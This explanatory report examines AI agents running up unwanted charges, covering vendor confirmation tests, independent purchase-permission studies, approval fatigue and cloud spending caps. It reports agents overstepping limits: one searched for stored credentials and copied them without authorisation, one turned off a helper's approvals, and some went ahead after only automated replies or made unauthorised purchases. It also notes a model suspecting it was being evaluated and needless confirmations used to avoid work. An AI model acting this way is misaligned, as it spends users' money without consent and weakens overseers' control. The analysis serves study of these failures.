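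| Okodi | A view of what the agents were doing | A monitoring platform, in development |
| PolicyLayer | Limits enforced outside the agent's own software | Software that enforces such limits |
| Anhaia | A step limit, a budget and a loop detector | A book that covers all three |
| RapidFlow Automation | Engineering discipline | Agent systems built for clients |

All five writers rely on the same few facts, but each writer's diagnosis matches that writer's product. Writers have used the $500 million story in the same way. Dhar (2026), a senior vice president of IBM Consulting, cites it in *Why the AI Boom Is Running Into a Cost Reckoning*, and nocode.tech uses it to recommend platforms with built-in controls instead of direct API access.

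These stories may be true despite the writers' commercial interest, and much of the advice is sensible. A step limit, for example, is easy to add and worth having even if nobody lost $47,000 without one. But the writers have little reason to question a figure that helps sell their products, and when they repeat it, one claim looks like many. They also emphasise the causes that their products address. Someone who read only these accounts might conclude that loops between agents cause most large bills, but the best-documented cases include rented servers and a bulk job.

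### What the collections count

The AI Incident Database, a curated collection, groups all reports of one event under a single entry to avoid counting it more than once. To qualify, an event must involve an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged, an entry shows that someone has made a credible enough report, not that an investigator has confirmed it. Fowler's egg purchase has an entry based on his column alone.

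This is a reasonable rule for a collection meant to help people learn from failures, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of how often failures happen. Someone has to notice the charge, publish an account and submit it. A customer who pays an unexpected $40 and changes a setting will probably not publish or submit anything.

A self-published study gives a count of 156 AI cost incidents but no data that a reader could check. Without a list of cases and sources, nobody can tell whether it counts the $47,000 story once or five times, or whether it includes the Bedrock bill as an agent loop.

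No peer-reviewed count or representative survey of overspending by agents appears to exist. Axios cites a survey by the consultancy Bain that asked nearly 1,000 companies what they had gained from AI. Forty percent reported cost savings below 10 percent, but a company's savings don't show whether its agents overspent.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

A rate needs a denominator, in this case the number of agent runs. It also needs the number of failures, including those nobody reported. If R is the number of genuine reported cases, s the share of all cases that people report, and N the number of runs, then:

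failure rate = R / (s × N)

Even if all 156 incidents in the self-published study were genuine and separate, they would be compatible with very different failure rates, as two hypothetical examples show. If people reported 1 percent of cases and there were 10 million runs, about one run in 640 went wrong. If people reported half of the cases and there were 10 billion runs, the rate was about one in 32 million, which is 50,000 times lower.

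Even what counts as a run is unclear. The Claude Code user who reported $6,000 of usage started a loop that made 46 checks, which could count as one run or 46. A rate per dollar spent or per month of use would avoid this problem, but it would need figures that are just as hard to find.

Published cases also overrepresent large losses, because people are more likely to report them. Suppose there were 1,000 overruns of $20 and ten of $20,000, and people published 1 percent of the small ones and half of the large ones. Readers would see ten small cases and five large ones. A third of the published cases would be large, compared with 1 percent of all cases, and the average loss would appear to be $6,680 instead of $218.

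Small successes are less newsworthy and get much less attention. In *How My First Claude Code on AWS Bedrock Experiment Cost Me $8.43*, a developer describes a single day's bill and credits budget alerts with preventing a larger one. This example involves the same service as the $30,000 case and is arguably more useful to someone setting up an account.

An amusing case can spread even when the sum is small. Fowler's eggs cost $31, and the story has outlasted many larger losses because an overpriced carton of eggs is easy to understand. RapidFlow's newsletter places the $47,000 loop alongside a Taco Bell customer who ordered 18,000 cups of water from the chain's voice AI, although a person placed that order, not an agent. Stories also spread more easily when the victim writes for a living, as Fowler and Albergotti do.

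The bias can also hide large losses, because a company may prefer to pay quietly rather than explain to customers or investors how an agent spent its money. Amazon's overruns came out through the press, and Mandiant's client remains anonymous. The largest corporate bills could therefore go unreported, even though forums have many posts about $500 mishaps.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS can measure this better than outsiders because they have records of each customer's usage, bills and refund requests. They could publish the share of accounts with a sudden increase in spending. They would still have to ask those customers whether they had approved the increase, because an agent stuck in a loop and a team working hard before a deadline can produce the same bill.

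## Developers' own tests of whether agents ask before buying

Nobody knows how many real agent runs end in an unwanted charge, but a developer can count the runs in its own tests. OpenAI has published such counts since January 2025. It gives its agents tasks that call for the user's approval and records how often they ask. The result is confirmation recall:

confirmation recall = actions for which the agent asked / actions that needed approval

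Since May 2025, OpenAI's agents have scored at or near 100 percent on the company's own tests of whether they ask before making a purchase. But OpenAI sells the agents, chose the tasks, and decided which actions needed approval.

### The tests behind Operator

OpenAI first tested Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling those it expected from users, such as requests to make purchases and manage email. It found 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have undone within a few minutes. In the other five, which were harder to reverse or possibly severe, the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

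Only the food order involved a payment. The sample was also small, so with five serious mistakes in 100 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 11 percent.

After training the model to ask for confirmation, OpenAI tested it on 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action. The model asked 92 percent of the time on average. OpenAI also wrote that confirmations had reduced the risk from mistakes by "approximately 90%", but did not show the calculation.

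The two percentages are so close that OpenAI may have counted every request for approval as a prevented mistake. That would be correct only if users rejected every bad action they were shown. If the agent asks 92 percent of the time and users reject 80 percent of the bad actions they are shown, mistakes fall by 74 percent. OpenAI may instead have rerun the 100 prompts and seen the mistakes fall from 13 to one, which is also a cut of about 90 percent but is based on very few cases.

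For the riskiest tasks, such as bank transactions, OpenAI wanted Operator to refuse outright. It did so in 94 percent of the test cases.

### The 2025 scores

| Agent | Recall at release | Recall restated in July 2025 | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | 90.8% | Not given |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% | 92.1% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | | 100% |

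In May, OpenAI repeated the test on the version of Operator built on o3. OpenAI wrote that Operator "now" asked before every financial transaction in the set, which suggests that the January model had sometimes failed to ask, as it did when it bought Fowler's eggs. The API version stayed on the older model, so developers who used it did not get the improvement.

ChatGPT agent scored 91.0 percent, between the two versions of Operator, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists at 90.8 and 92.1 percent. OpenAI had earlier reported scores above 91.0 percent for both versions, and it does not explain why they are now lower. A revised set of tasks or stricter grading could have lowered both scores.

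OpenAI also considered 91.0 percent an underestimate, because the test had wrongly marked many of the agent's answers as failures. It gave no corrected figure. If half the failures were wrongly marked, the true score would be 95.5 percent.

These differences are too small to show a trend, since chance alone could move a score of 92 percent on 607 tasks by about two points in either direction. The result for financial transactions is more notable, though ChatGPT agent did worse on a related test. It refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, 89 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the o3 version of Operator. Money did not necessarily move when the agent failed to refuse, since it could still have asked for approval.

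### The 2026 scores

OpenAI replaced the test in March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the new version as improved and also gives results for two older models. OpenAI does not define the new scores. They are presumably still recall, but they are not comparable with the 2025 scores. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) continue the series of results. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna.

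| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

OpenAI rounds these scores to the nearest whole percent, so a score of 100 percent could include as many as one miss in 200. Sol's 98 percent is not clearly worse than GPT-5.5's 100 percent. In a test of 100 cases, the difference would be two missed confirmations, which could easily be chance.

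However, OpenAI also found that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely. It attributed such behaviour in coding work partly to models assuming that anything not explicitly prohibited was allowed. In one case, a user had asked Sol to keep a job running. When the job could not read its cloud files, Sol, without authorisation, searched for stored login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The agent that ran up dev112's $453 bill used his API keys in much the same way.

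In September, OpenAI published a harder test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The test counted what the agents did, including unauthorised transactions. The tasks took place in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions intended to provoke mistakes, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without its confirmation policy, which gives written instructions on when to stop and ask.

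| Model | Unauthorized transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Users get the policy by default, so the right-hand column is closer to what they would experience. Because OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, the result does not mean that Astra makes an unauthorized payment in one purchase out of 23. Sol, which scored 98 percent on financial transactions in July, still had a rate of 7.4 percent on these tasks. The two tests count different things, so the gap is hard to interpret exactly, but it suggests that a near-perfect recall score depends on test purchases that are easy to recognise.

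Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran tests unrelated to shopping on Astra before its release. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on the setting. If that suspicion makes a model more careful, it will behave better in tests than at a real checkout.

OpenAI's figures also don't show whether other companies' agents ask before buying. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* includes evaluations on Online Mind2Web and WebVoyager, two standard tests of whether an agent can complete tasks on websites. An agent can complete a task without asking permission, so a good score on either test is no evidence that it would ask before buying.

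### What 92 and 100 percent allow

At 92 percent recall, the chance that an agent misses at least one confirmation in ten independent purchases is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57, or 57 percent

This assumes that the average for all 20 categories applies to purchases, which OpenAI did not report separately in January 2025. At Sol's 98 percent, the chance is 18 percent over ten purchases and 64 percent over 50. A household that orders twice a week would make 50 purchases in about six months.

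Real purchases are not fully independent, because an agent that misreads one shop's order button will probably misread it again next week. Misses would then be concentrated among that shop's customers, and many other users would never see one. A missed confirmation also does no harm if the user wanted the item at that price, so 57 percent is not the chance of losing money.

Even a perfect score does not rule out failures. OpenAI did not publish how Operator's 607 tasks were divided among the 20 categories, but an even split would include about 30 financial transactions. With that many, an agent that fails 10 percent of the time would still have a 4 percent chance of passing them all, and one that fails 5 percent of the time would have about a one in five chance.

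If an agent passes n independent cases without a miss, the highest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent asks before buying in all 30 test cases, its true rate of failing to ask could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. OpenAI would need about 300 cases without a failure to lower that limit to 1 percent, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 percent.

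OpenAI may have run more financial cases by July 2025. It reported that ChatGPT agent asked before 99.9 percent of high-stakes communications. If that figure is a simple share of trials, OpenAI ran at least 667, more than all the tasks in Operator's original test, so it had either enlarged the set or run some tasks several times. If it tested financial transactions as heavily, a perfect score would make a failure rate above about 0.4 percent unlikely on tasks like those in the test. But the evidence would be much weaker if many trials repeated the same task, such as 20 runs at one checkout instead of one run at each of 20.

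### What recall leaves out

These tests give an agent full credit for asking, even if the user doesn't read the question or the question contains wrong information. If Operator had asked Fowler to approve the mistaken total for his eggs, which was lower than the actual bill, the request would have counted as a success.

The agent also has to recognise when it has reached the final step. The people who build a test know which click places the order, but the model has to work this out from the page. It may misread the order button, which is one possible cause of the egg purchase, but recall reflects this mistake only if the test includes a page that causes it. Even then, the score is the same whether the model misread the button or recognised the purchase and ignored its instructions, and a developer would have to fix these two faults differently.

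Asking for permission is little use unless the agent waits for a real answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks in which it could attack systems outside its assignment. OpenAI reports that Astra tried to ask for permission in 81 percent of cases, but in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its reasoning shows it had recognised the messages as automated. An agent that did this at a checkout could have perfect recall and still buy something nobody had approved.

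An agent can also remove confirmation steps that would have come later. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding work, a user asked Astra to set up a helper that would check for failing tests every hour and fix them. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions and put it on a schedule. That one decision could affect every later run of the helper. Such behaviour was rare. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for misconduct at least this severe in 34 of 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

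OpenAI's confirmation scores also cover only computer use, in which the agent works through a screen. They don't measure whether a coding agent like dev112's, whose scripts made paid requests without reaching an order button, would ask before spending money.

### Watch mode

OpenAI designed watch mode to help when the model fails to ask. In Operator, it paused the agent on certain high-risk sites if the user was away. OpenAI changed the trigger for ChatGPT agent, so that watch mode came on when the agent's visual browser entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run.

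The change could affect shopping. If a user asks ChatGPT agent to find a discount code in their email and then order shoes, opening the email account turns on watch mode, which should stay on when the agent moves to the shoe shop. If the user walks away before the checkout, the agent should pause even if the model would not have asked for approval. If the user supplies the code directly, the agent doesn't need to open the email account, and watch mode may never start.

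OpenAI lists confirmations and watch mode as its two safeguards against ChatGPT agent making a mistake or failing to ask. Watch mode complements confirmations because it does not require the model to recognise a purchase. But it only checks that the user is present, and someone can keep the page open while looking at something else. OpenAI published no test of how often watch mode prevents a mistake, and wrote that it might revisit the feature as its other safeguards improved.

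### When asking becomes a fault

An agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall but be almost useless. Even a low rate of unnecessary questions adds up. If an errand takes 40 steps and only one needs approval, an agent that asks at that step and at 5 percent of the others will make about three requests on average, about two of them unnecessary.

OpenAI treats needless questions as a fault. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its tests for deceptive behaviour, because earlier research had found the habit in GPT-5.1 Thinking. An unnecessary question can be deceptive because a model can use it to avoid work. The GPT-5.6 card describes a test called Confirmation Consent, which measures whether a second model can detect from an agent's reasoning that the agent is asking for permission when the task is clear and no policy requires it.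 The test does not measure how often shoppers get needless questions.

OpenAI has published figures on how often Operator refuses acceptable requests and how often it fails to refuse harmful ones. The first version wrongly refused 30 percent of acceptable requests in one test. The o3 version refused 13 percent, and it also refused more of the harmful requests. Figures on how often an agent asks unnecessarily before buying, and how often it fails to ask when it should, would show whether it had become better at recognising when to ask or had only started asking more often.

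How often an agent should ask before buying depends on the job. A company that orders the same printer paper every week may not want to confirm each order, but a person booking a flight probably wants to be asked. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into its models. It now trains them to follow written policies, so it can correct its rules for high-risk actions without retraining the model.

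OpenAI's scores are less informative about other companies' products because developers can write custom policies. If a developer's policy seldom requires approval, its customers will see fewer approval requests than the scores suggest. The policy text can make a large difference. In the Astra results, Sol made unauthorized transactions about five times as often without the confirmation policy. Astra's rate was only 1.6 times as high without it, so Astra seems to depend less on written instructions.

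Users, who pay for the purchases, had less control than developers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it said the model could also follow confirmation policies set by users, such as stricter rules in some areas, but it did not offer users that option at launch.

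## Independent experiments on purchase decisions and approval prompts

An agent may know which shoes a customer would like without having permission to buy them. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested sixteen language models on this distinction and compared the models' choices with those of fifteen people. The researchers work for ZOZO, a Japanese online fashion retailer, and did not build any of the models.

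### Knowing what a user wants and being allowed to buy it

Each fashion case started from a real Amazon customer whose reviews kept returning to one concern, such as fit. The hotel cases used concerns from Booking.com reviews. In the most favourable version, the product suited the customer's taste, the product information settled the concern, the price was normal, the item was in stock and the customer could return it. The researchers then usually changed one detail at a time, so they could tell which one had affected the decision. They varied four conditions that bear on permission:

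- **Product evidence:** the information about the customer's concern was missing, or reviews disagreed about it.
- **Reversibility:** the sale was final.
- **Price:** the item cost more or less of the customer's stated limit.
- **Urgency:** stock was low.

Fifteen people played the customer and chose the most they would let the agent do: not buy, ask for confirmation before buying, or buy automatically. They gave 1,110 answers on 270 cases. Even in the most favourable version, they did not allow an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers.

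The models' decisions depended heavily on the customer's standing instruction, which had five levels, from buying only if certain to just buying the best match. In fashion cases with missing or contradictory product evidence, the models held back essentially every time under the most cautious wording and 60 percent of the time under the most permissive. Even under the most permissive wording, GPT-5.5 and several Gemini models nearly always held back, while GPT-5-mini almost never did. When the sale was final, the average rate of holding back fell from 92 percent to 17 percent. A low-stock warning made the models more likely to buy on weak evidence, by 12 percentage points under the most permissive wording.

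Each model had to record whether the product information was adequate. In 60 percent of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had recorded the information as missing or contradictory, so a better reading of the page would not have prevented those purchases.

A stated price limit worked much better. Under neutral or permissive instructions, the models bought just as readily when the price was 90 percent of the limit as when it was 12 percent, but they bought in only 0.4 percent of cases when it was 20 percent over the limit. This is encouraging for the shopper who wants a filter for under $40, but the test displayed the price next to the limit, and a real shop may add a delivery charge on the last page.

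The researchers also counted how often each model bought something that a participant had not authorised it to buy automatically. They then gave the model a short list of that participant's rules, derived from the participant's answers, and tested it again. These are six of the sixteen results:

| Model | Bought without authorisation | With the participant's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
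| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

The rates in the first column are high partly because the researchers told the models in the prompt that the customer wanted the purchase completed and did not want to be contacted unless truly necessary. When asked only to suggest an option, the models stopped at a recommendation. The figures are therefore weak evidence about requests like the one Fowler made when he asked Operator to find eggs. They are more relevant to someone who tells an agent to keep the house stocked and then disputes whether that instruction permitted a particular purchase.

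The rules helped every model, but the models also missed more of the purchases that the participant would have allowed (36 percent, compared with 15 percent). The test was fairly easy because the researchers had derived the rules from the same cases.

In a separate test, a simple statistical model predicted whether a person would allow an automatic purchase in new cases. Given 30 to 40 of that person's earlier answers, it was typically right 79 percent of the time. But predicting "no" every time would have been right about two-thirds of the time, because people allowed automatic purchases in only about a quarter of fashion cases and half of hotel cases. For the one participant who judged every case, answers about clothes were also a poor guide to answers about hotels.

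No one in this experiment could lose money, and the participants were judging on behalf of an invented customer. They might be stricter with their own money, or more relaxed about an item they really wanted. Agreement between participants was also low, about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models read a card that clearly labelled the return policy and the price limit. When the researchers gave five models the same facts in a wordy product page, weak evidence still made the models hold back, though slightly less. The experiment is good evidence about which details change a model's decision, but it doesn't measure how often agents make unwanted purchases in real shops.

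### Harmless instructions on risky pages

Unlike the shopping cases, which gave the model every relevant fact, *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents on problems they had to discover as they worked. It used 300 ordinary-sounding instructions for a simulated desktop, each leading to a harmful page or result. Two of the twelve categories, risky financial websites (such as gambling sites) and deceptive agreements, have clear financial consequences. The table shows the number of tasks in which each agent caused harm at least once in three runs.

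| Agent | Risky financial websites (20 tasks) | Deceptive agreements (13 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models | 19 or 20 each | 13 each |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 8 |

The open models never explicitly refused a task. The two Claude models sometimes refused, but each went ahead at least once in at least three-quarters of the financial website tasks. In one case, Opus identified a site as a "sports betting and gambling website" and still wrote a guide to trading on it.

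Counting the worst of three runs makes the agents look less reliable than a single run would. Sonnet failed 15 of 20 tasks by this count, but it may have failed as few as 25 percent of all runs, if each of those tasks went wrong only once, or as many as 75 percent, if each went wrong all three times.

When the Claude models refused a task in the study, they almost always did so at the first step. This is a problem for shopping, where the final price and the order button appear last. But Ding and colleagues used an isolated virtual machine with invented financial details, and the recorded harm was often text the agent wrote. Their results show how readily these agents continued with the tasks, but not how much money a user would have lost.

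### Agents with a few cents to spend

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested twelve models on 80 tasks each that involved buying data from simulated sellers. The agents paid tiny amounts of real money in USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit, and could spend up to a budget without asking for approval. The benchmark therefore tests how well agents spend when they already have permission, and doesn't test whether they ask for it.

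About one in eight runs (119 of 960) contained a payment or budget error. Five models made none, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, while DeepSeek V4 Pro made errors in 35 percent of its tasks. Making no errors in 80 tasks is still consistent with a true error rate of up to 3.7 percent, by the same calculation as for OpenAI's confirmation tests.

Few of the failures seem to have involved going over budget. The models completed 94 percent of the tasks built around a tight budget, and the researchers don't list overspending among the main reasons for failure. The two most common reasons were paying twice for the same item and paying more than the listed price, with 55 runs each. A spending limit would have let most of these payments through because they were within budget.

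In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, a seller asked for a second payment for a document. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid another 0.1 cents, while Opus 5.5 refused and bought the document elsewhere for 1 cent. Sonnet failed the task and Opus passed, although Sonnet spent less in total (1.3 cents, compared with 2.2). Sonnet paid again all nine times that a seller asked, but this error rate is a poor measure of how much money was lost.

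The models cost far more to run than they spent on purchases. On a separate set of research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of less than a cent on data and $2.20 on tokens. A purchase budget of a few cents would have applied to less than 1 percent of the total cost.

The benchmark used real payments, so it shows that a mistaken payment can go through and not be reversed. It can't show how an agent would handle buying a $600 flight, and each model attempted each task only once. The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the service that connected the models to the test and so has an interest in agents that pay for things.

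### What people do when an agent asks

OpenAI's recall scores do not measure how users answer approval prompts. Yan (2026) studied this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* by having 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, including two purchases: $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

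One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and prompted people to approve or refuse the rest. People in the third group first set their own rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Asked about everything | Model decided when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
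| Approved the $12 insurance | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |

Altogether, people approved these purchases 100 of the 218 times the agent asked, even though the request described the purchase and gave the amount. An agent that always asks for approval can therefore still leave its user paying for extras the user never thought of buying.

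Across all seven unrequested actions, people who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action individually. Yan added people to the rules group after the original random assignment, but the original sample alone gave a similar result. For spending, 31 of the 35 people in the rules group chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent tried to buy something.

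The reason isn't clear from the experiment, but setting rules may have made people feel they had already been careful. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control doesn't show how well a permission system protects people.

Participants were spending imaginary money, so real shoppers would probably refuse the $25 charge more often. Some participants may also have thought that travel insurance was a good idea. The comparison between the groups is more useful than the approval rates, because the money was imaginary in every group.

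### Whether frequent requests wear people down

There is far more data on coding agents, which may ask for approval dozens of times in a session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of permission requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had earlier reported an Anthropic figure of 93 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

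A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue on its own. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 percent. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

In a more informative test, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, according to the software company Hyrax. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The decline fits the fatigue explanation, but even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Many may not have understood what the commands did, which rest would not have fixed.

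Hyrax also notes that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. They may also reject plans more often because plans need changing more often. Neither figure involves shopping. Most people understand a price more easily than a command, so a shopper might stay alert for longer, but we can't know that from the test.

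### The case for asking less

If users' attention is limited, an agent that asks them to approve trivial actions may leave them less careful when it asks about an expensive one. Fewer requests could then protect users better, provided the agent still asks about consequential actions.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked through this argument with a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ earlier requests is:

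r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If the reviewer can handle 25 requests before tiring, they catch every dangerous action at first, then their reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20 percent. In a set of 125 actions by coding agents, asking the reviewer about all of them let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only the riskiest 64 percent let 42 percent through.

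Turan acknowledges that the advantage of asking for approval less often follows from the assumed curve. The simulation had no human participants, and its curve starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about one in six dangerous commands when they were fresh. The simulation shows that asking less often could be safer, but a shop can't use it to determine how many requests are too many.

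Yan's experiment partly tests this with real people. In one group, a model decided when to ask for approval. It cut the requests from 18 to 10 and still asked about all seven unrequested actions, which is close to ideal. People in that group blocked 54 percent of those actions, compared with 60 percent in the group that had to answer every request, so the experiment shows no sign that fewer requests made people more careful. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, and fewer requests might still help over a longer day.

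Anthropic's evidence instead supports letting software decide. In the test that Hyrax describes, an automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Tired testers blocked 5 percent, and restoring them to their early performance would have raised that only to 17 percent, so fatigue explains little of the difference. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to remove the approval requests, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes.

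Purchases would be harder for a classifier to judge than dangerous commands. Almost nobody wants an agent to destroy their files, but people disagree about whether it should buy a well-reviewed jacket at a normal price. The user's answer to an approval prompt supplies information that the classifier doesn't have.

Shimizu and colleagues tried a compromise in which a second, cheaper model checked the product evidence before each purchase and asked the user only if the evidence was too weak. Under the most permissive instruction, this stopped every purchase on weak evidence and led to 181 requests for approval, compared with 657 if the agents had always asked. The researchers had created the gaps in the evidence themselves, which made them easier to detect than gaps on a real shop's page. No user had to answer the requests.

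The check also covers only one reason to ask for approval. It tests the product information, not whether anybody wanted the product, so it would probably have allowed the $25 lounge pass if the description was clear. It also allowed purchases in the most favourable cases, even though more than half of the participants' answers in those cases withheld permission to buy automatically.

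## Why spending limits on API and cloud accounts did not stop the bills

An account limit works even when nobody is reviewing approval requests, provided that it stops the spending. Dev112's $600 monthly limit with OpenAI did not prevent his $812 bill for July. Many customers have only a budget alert. Others have a cap that acts too late, doesn't cover the service the agent uses, or is far higher than what they would want to lose.

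These are the main controls that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) described in their documents in late 2026:

| Control | Does it stop spending? | How late it can be | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | No | Not given | No |
| OpenAI hard limit | Yes | Slightly late | No |
| Tier caps at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Gemini API | Yes | Not given | Yes, except for some large customers |
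| Anthropic customer-set limit | Yes, with gaps | Not given | No |
| Gemini API project cap | Yes | About 10 minutes | No |
| Google Cloud alerts-only budget | No | Up to 24 hours | No |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Yes, for four services | Sooner than an alert | No |
| AWS budget alert | No | 8 to 12 hours between updates | No |
| AWS budget action | Only what the customer selected | Same as the alert | No |
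| AWS anomaly detection | No | Up to 24 hours | Yes, for new users of its cost tool |
| AWS spend limit | Yes | Not given | No |
| Prepaid credit | Yes, unless it refills | Usually minutes | For most new API accounts |
| Automatic top-up | No, it adds money | Not applicable | At OpenAI only |
| Rate limits | No, they slow it | Immediate | Yes |

### An alert mistaken for a cap

According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, requests fail when spending reaches a customer's "monthly spend limit" only if the customer has also turned on a separate switch, "Enforce a hard limit". A customer who enters an amount but misses the switch can keep spending past it.

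This may have happened to dev112, but OpenAI may not have offered the switch in July. In the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a developer quotes an earlier description of OpenAI's project budgets, under which requests over the limit would still go through. In another thread, *I’d like OpenAI to allow setting a hard limit as well*, someone replies that a hard limit "used to exist, but no more".

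A working $600 cap would have saved dev112 at most $212, because about $359 of his July bill came from other use. It would also have cut off his own application's access to OpenAI until August unless he raised the cap.

Google Cloud makes the difference between alerts and caps clearer, because customers choose "Alerts only" or "Spend cap enforcement" when they create a budget. But its caps became generally available only in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). In September, AWS announced spend limits that pause a whole project, but *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) reports that only some customers had them by mid-October. Neither company's limits existed in this form in May, when an agent rented the servers for its DN42 scan.

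### Late figures and partial cover

A budget can only respond to charges that have reached the billing system. AWS updates its budget figures up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs may pass the threshold before it can notify the customer. It also sends an alert about actual costs only once per budget period, so a customer with a monthly budget who misses the email will not get another for that threshold until the next month. Forecasts could give an earlier warning, but AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make one.

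Anomaly detection looks for unusual spending, so the customer doesn't have to guess the right threshold. Since March 2023, AWS has set it up automatically for new users of Cost Explorer, its cost-tracking tool (AWS, 2023). However, AWS can take up to 24 hours to detect an anomaly, and it needs ten days of history for a newly used service. If the DN42 operator had never rented servers on that account, AWS would have had no history to compare the spending with. Gradual overspending may also escape notice, because after a few weeks it looks normal.

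Google Cloud typically needs up to 24 hours to calculate the actual spending on which its alerts are based. Its spend caps use faster estimates based on list prices. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* still advises customers to set the cap slightly below their real limit, because they pay for anything spent before the cap takes effect. Requests already in progress also finish and are billed.

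Each Google Cloud cap applies to one service in one project. At release, the eligible services were the Gemini API, Google's agent platform and two services for running code. Ordinary rented servers and storage were not eligible and keep running and incurring charges, so an agent that rented five large servers on Google Cloud would not have triggered a cap.

An AWS customer can attach an action to a budget. According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, the action can block permission to rent more servers or stop particular servers that the customer has selected. Neither option suits an agent that rents servers by itself. The DN42 operator could not have selected the five servers before they existed, and blocking new rentals would have left those five running. AWS also warns that a group that scales automatically will restart or replace any of its servers that a budget action stops.

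Anthropic lets customers divide an account into workspaces, each with its own limit. But its *Rate limits* warns that a limit on the default workspace may not count or stop some usage, including sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents and some use of Claude Code. A limit set there to control an agent may therefore fail. The limit on the whole organisation does cover this usage.

### Monthly caps that are too high

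Anthropic and Google also impose spending caps automatically. Anthropic's standard tiers have monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. Google's *Billing* lists caps of $250 and $2,000 for the first two paid tiers of the Gemini API, and $20,000 to $100,000 or more for the third.

The lower caps would have prevented most of the reported five-figure bills, at least for spending on models. But the highest caps protect the provider more than the customer. A developer who normally spends $2,000 a month on Anthropic's top standard tier could spend a hundred times that before reaching the cap.

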